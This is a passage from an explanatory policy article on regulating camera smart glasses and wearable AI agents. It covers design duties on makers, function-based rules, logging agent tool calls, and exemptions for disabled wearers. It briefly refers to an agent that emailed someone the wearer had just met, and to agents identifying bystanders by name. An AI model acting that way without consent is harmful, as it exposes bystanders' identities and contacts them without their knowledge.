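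Even a perfect ban on face matching would let a wearable agent search for a bystander by name once she introduced herself. To prevent that, legislators would have to ban looking people up, which hardly anyone supports.

### Duties on makers

Regulators can find Meta, which dominates the market, more easily than they can find an individual wearer. The EDPB wants glasses to make recording obvious through bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs. According to CNIL, Canada's privacy commissioner advises people to favour devices with physical mute buttons or sliding camera covers. The GDPR already requires companies to apply data protection by design and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

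Jakub Zientala, an EU public affairs consultant interviewed in *Do Smart Glasses Need Tougher Privacy Safeguards?* (Carey, 2026), considers design requirements more practical than a ban. *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) goes further and argues against technology-specific rules altogether. It recommends punishing misuse under existing laws and passing a comprehensive American privacy law. Existing laws cover stalking and voyeurism, but they are much weaker against the café scene, which may not break any law in Los Angeles, and the US doesn't yet have a comprehensive federal privacy law.

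A law could also require some limits on agents, such as asking before they contact someone the wearer has just met, which could have stopped the evening email. It would not bind a hobbyist who runs open-source software, but few people will set up their own agent, and most of the harm from a mass-market product comes from its defaults.

### Rules by function

Function-based rules would set separate conditions for recording, identifying, inferring, remembering and acting, whatever the device looks like. A secret face search would face many more limits than a restaurant review dictated into the same glasses.

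According to CNIL, Japan's privacy regulator expects more care with camera systems that extract facial features than with ordinary video surveillance. A business that uses someone's face to choose advertisements must specify that purpose even if it deletes the image immediately. Under this principle, a wearable device couldn't escape regulation by deleting images after using them.

The German industry association Bitkom wants rules that distinguish between functions. Its *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) separates capturing, processing and storing data, and argues that a working camera isn't necessarily recording. This distinction is useful for glasses that read a menu aloud. It would be dangerous if lawmakers treated anything unstored as harmless, because an agent could identify a bystander, tell the wearer her name and store nothing.

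Enforcement is the main weakness of a rule against agents looking up bystanders. Bystanders can't see a search, so enforcement would depend on agents keeping records of their tool calls. This is feasible, since VisionClaw already logs its tool calls. But a complete log of whom a wearer met and looked up would itself be a serious privacy risk. A law could limit the log to actions concerning other people, require its deletion after a few months, and allow only a regulator or court investigating a complaint to see it. Even then, somebody has to suspect a search before complaining.

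### Blind and disabled wearers

Strict bans would most affect people who depend on these devices. A blind customer may use camera glasses to find an empty table, and Liu Shanshan needs live captions to follow what her friends say. Under an all-party consent rule, she might have to ask everyone within range for permission before joining a conversation. PPC Land reports that Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland, so a café that banned the glasses would turn some of these people away.

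Exemptions are one response, but they are hard to draft. SB 1130 exempted hearing aids and communication devices that people use to overcome impaired hearing or a communication disorder. As the legislature's analysis describes it, this exemption would have covered Liu's captions but not a blind person's camera. The Hamburg commissioner would let visually impaired wearers rely on legitimate interest in some cases, partly because a cane or guide dog often makes them recognisable. That reasoning would help people with less visible disabilities less, and they shouldn't have to explain their health to a waiter. Disability law may also require venues to make exceptions. Britain's Equality Act, for instance, requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers.

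Another reply is that most assistive uses don't need the functions that worry bystanders most. Reading a menu or avoiding a chair doesn't require a stranger's name, and captions can disappear when the conversation ends. Rules based on function could permit these uses for everyone, so nobody would have to prove a disability. In its guide, Bitkom calls for accessibility to be a binding test for any regulation, and such rules could pass it much more easily than a ban on the device.

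Disabled people are bystanders too, and a blind person cannot see a recording light. Soares reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, told ministers that the devices must comply with EU law despite their benefits for medicine and disabled people. Virkkunen expressed confidence in the existing rules.

The conflict is hardest for people with failing memories, because they need the functions that a strict law would restrict. In September 2024 the ICO accepted an augmented-reality app for smart glasses into a programme that helps developers comply with the law. The app reminds people about tasks and objects around the house and does some of its processing on the device. Reminders about objects don't require identifying anyone, but a man with dementia also wants to know who has just sat down beside him. His family and carers can agree in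 advance to let his glasses recognise them. Under a strict law, if a stranger sat down at his table in a café, the glasses could not name her until she introduced herself, and he would need her permission to keep what she told him.
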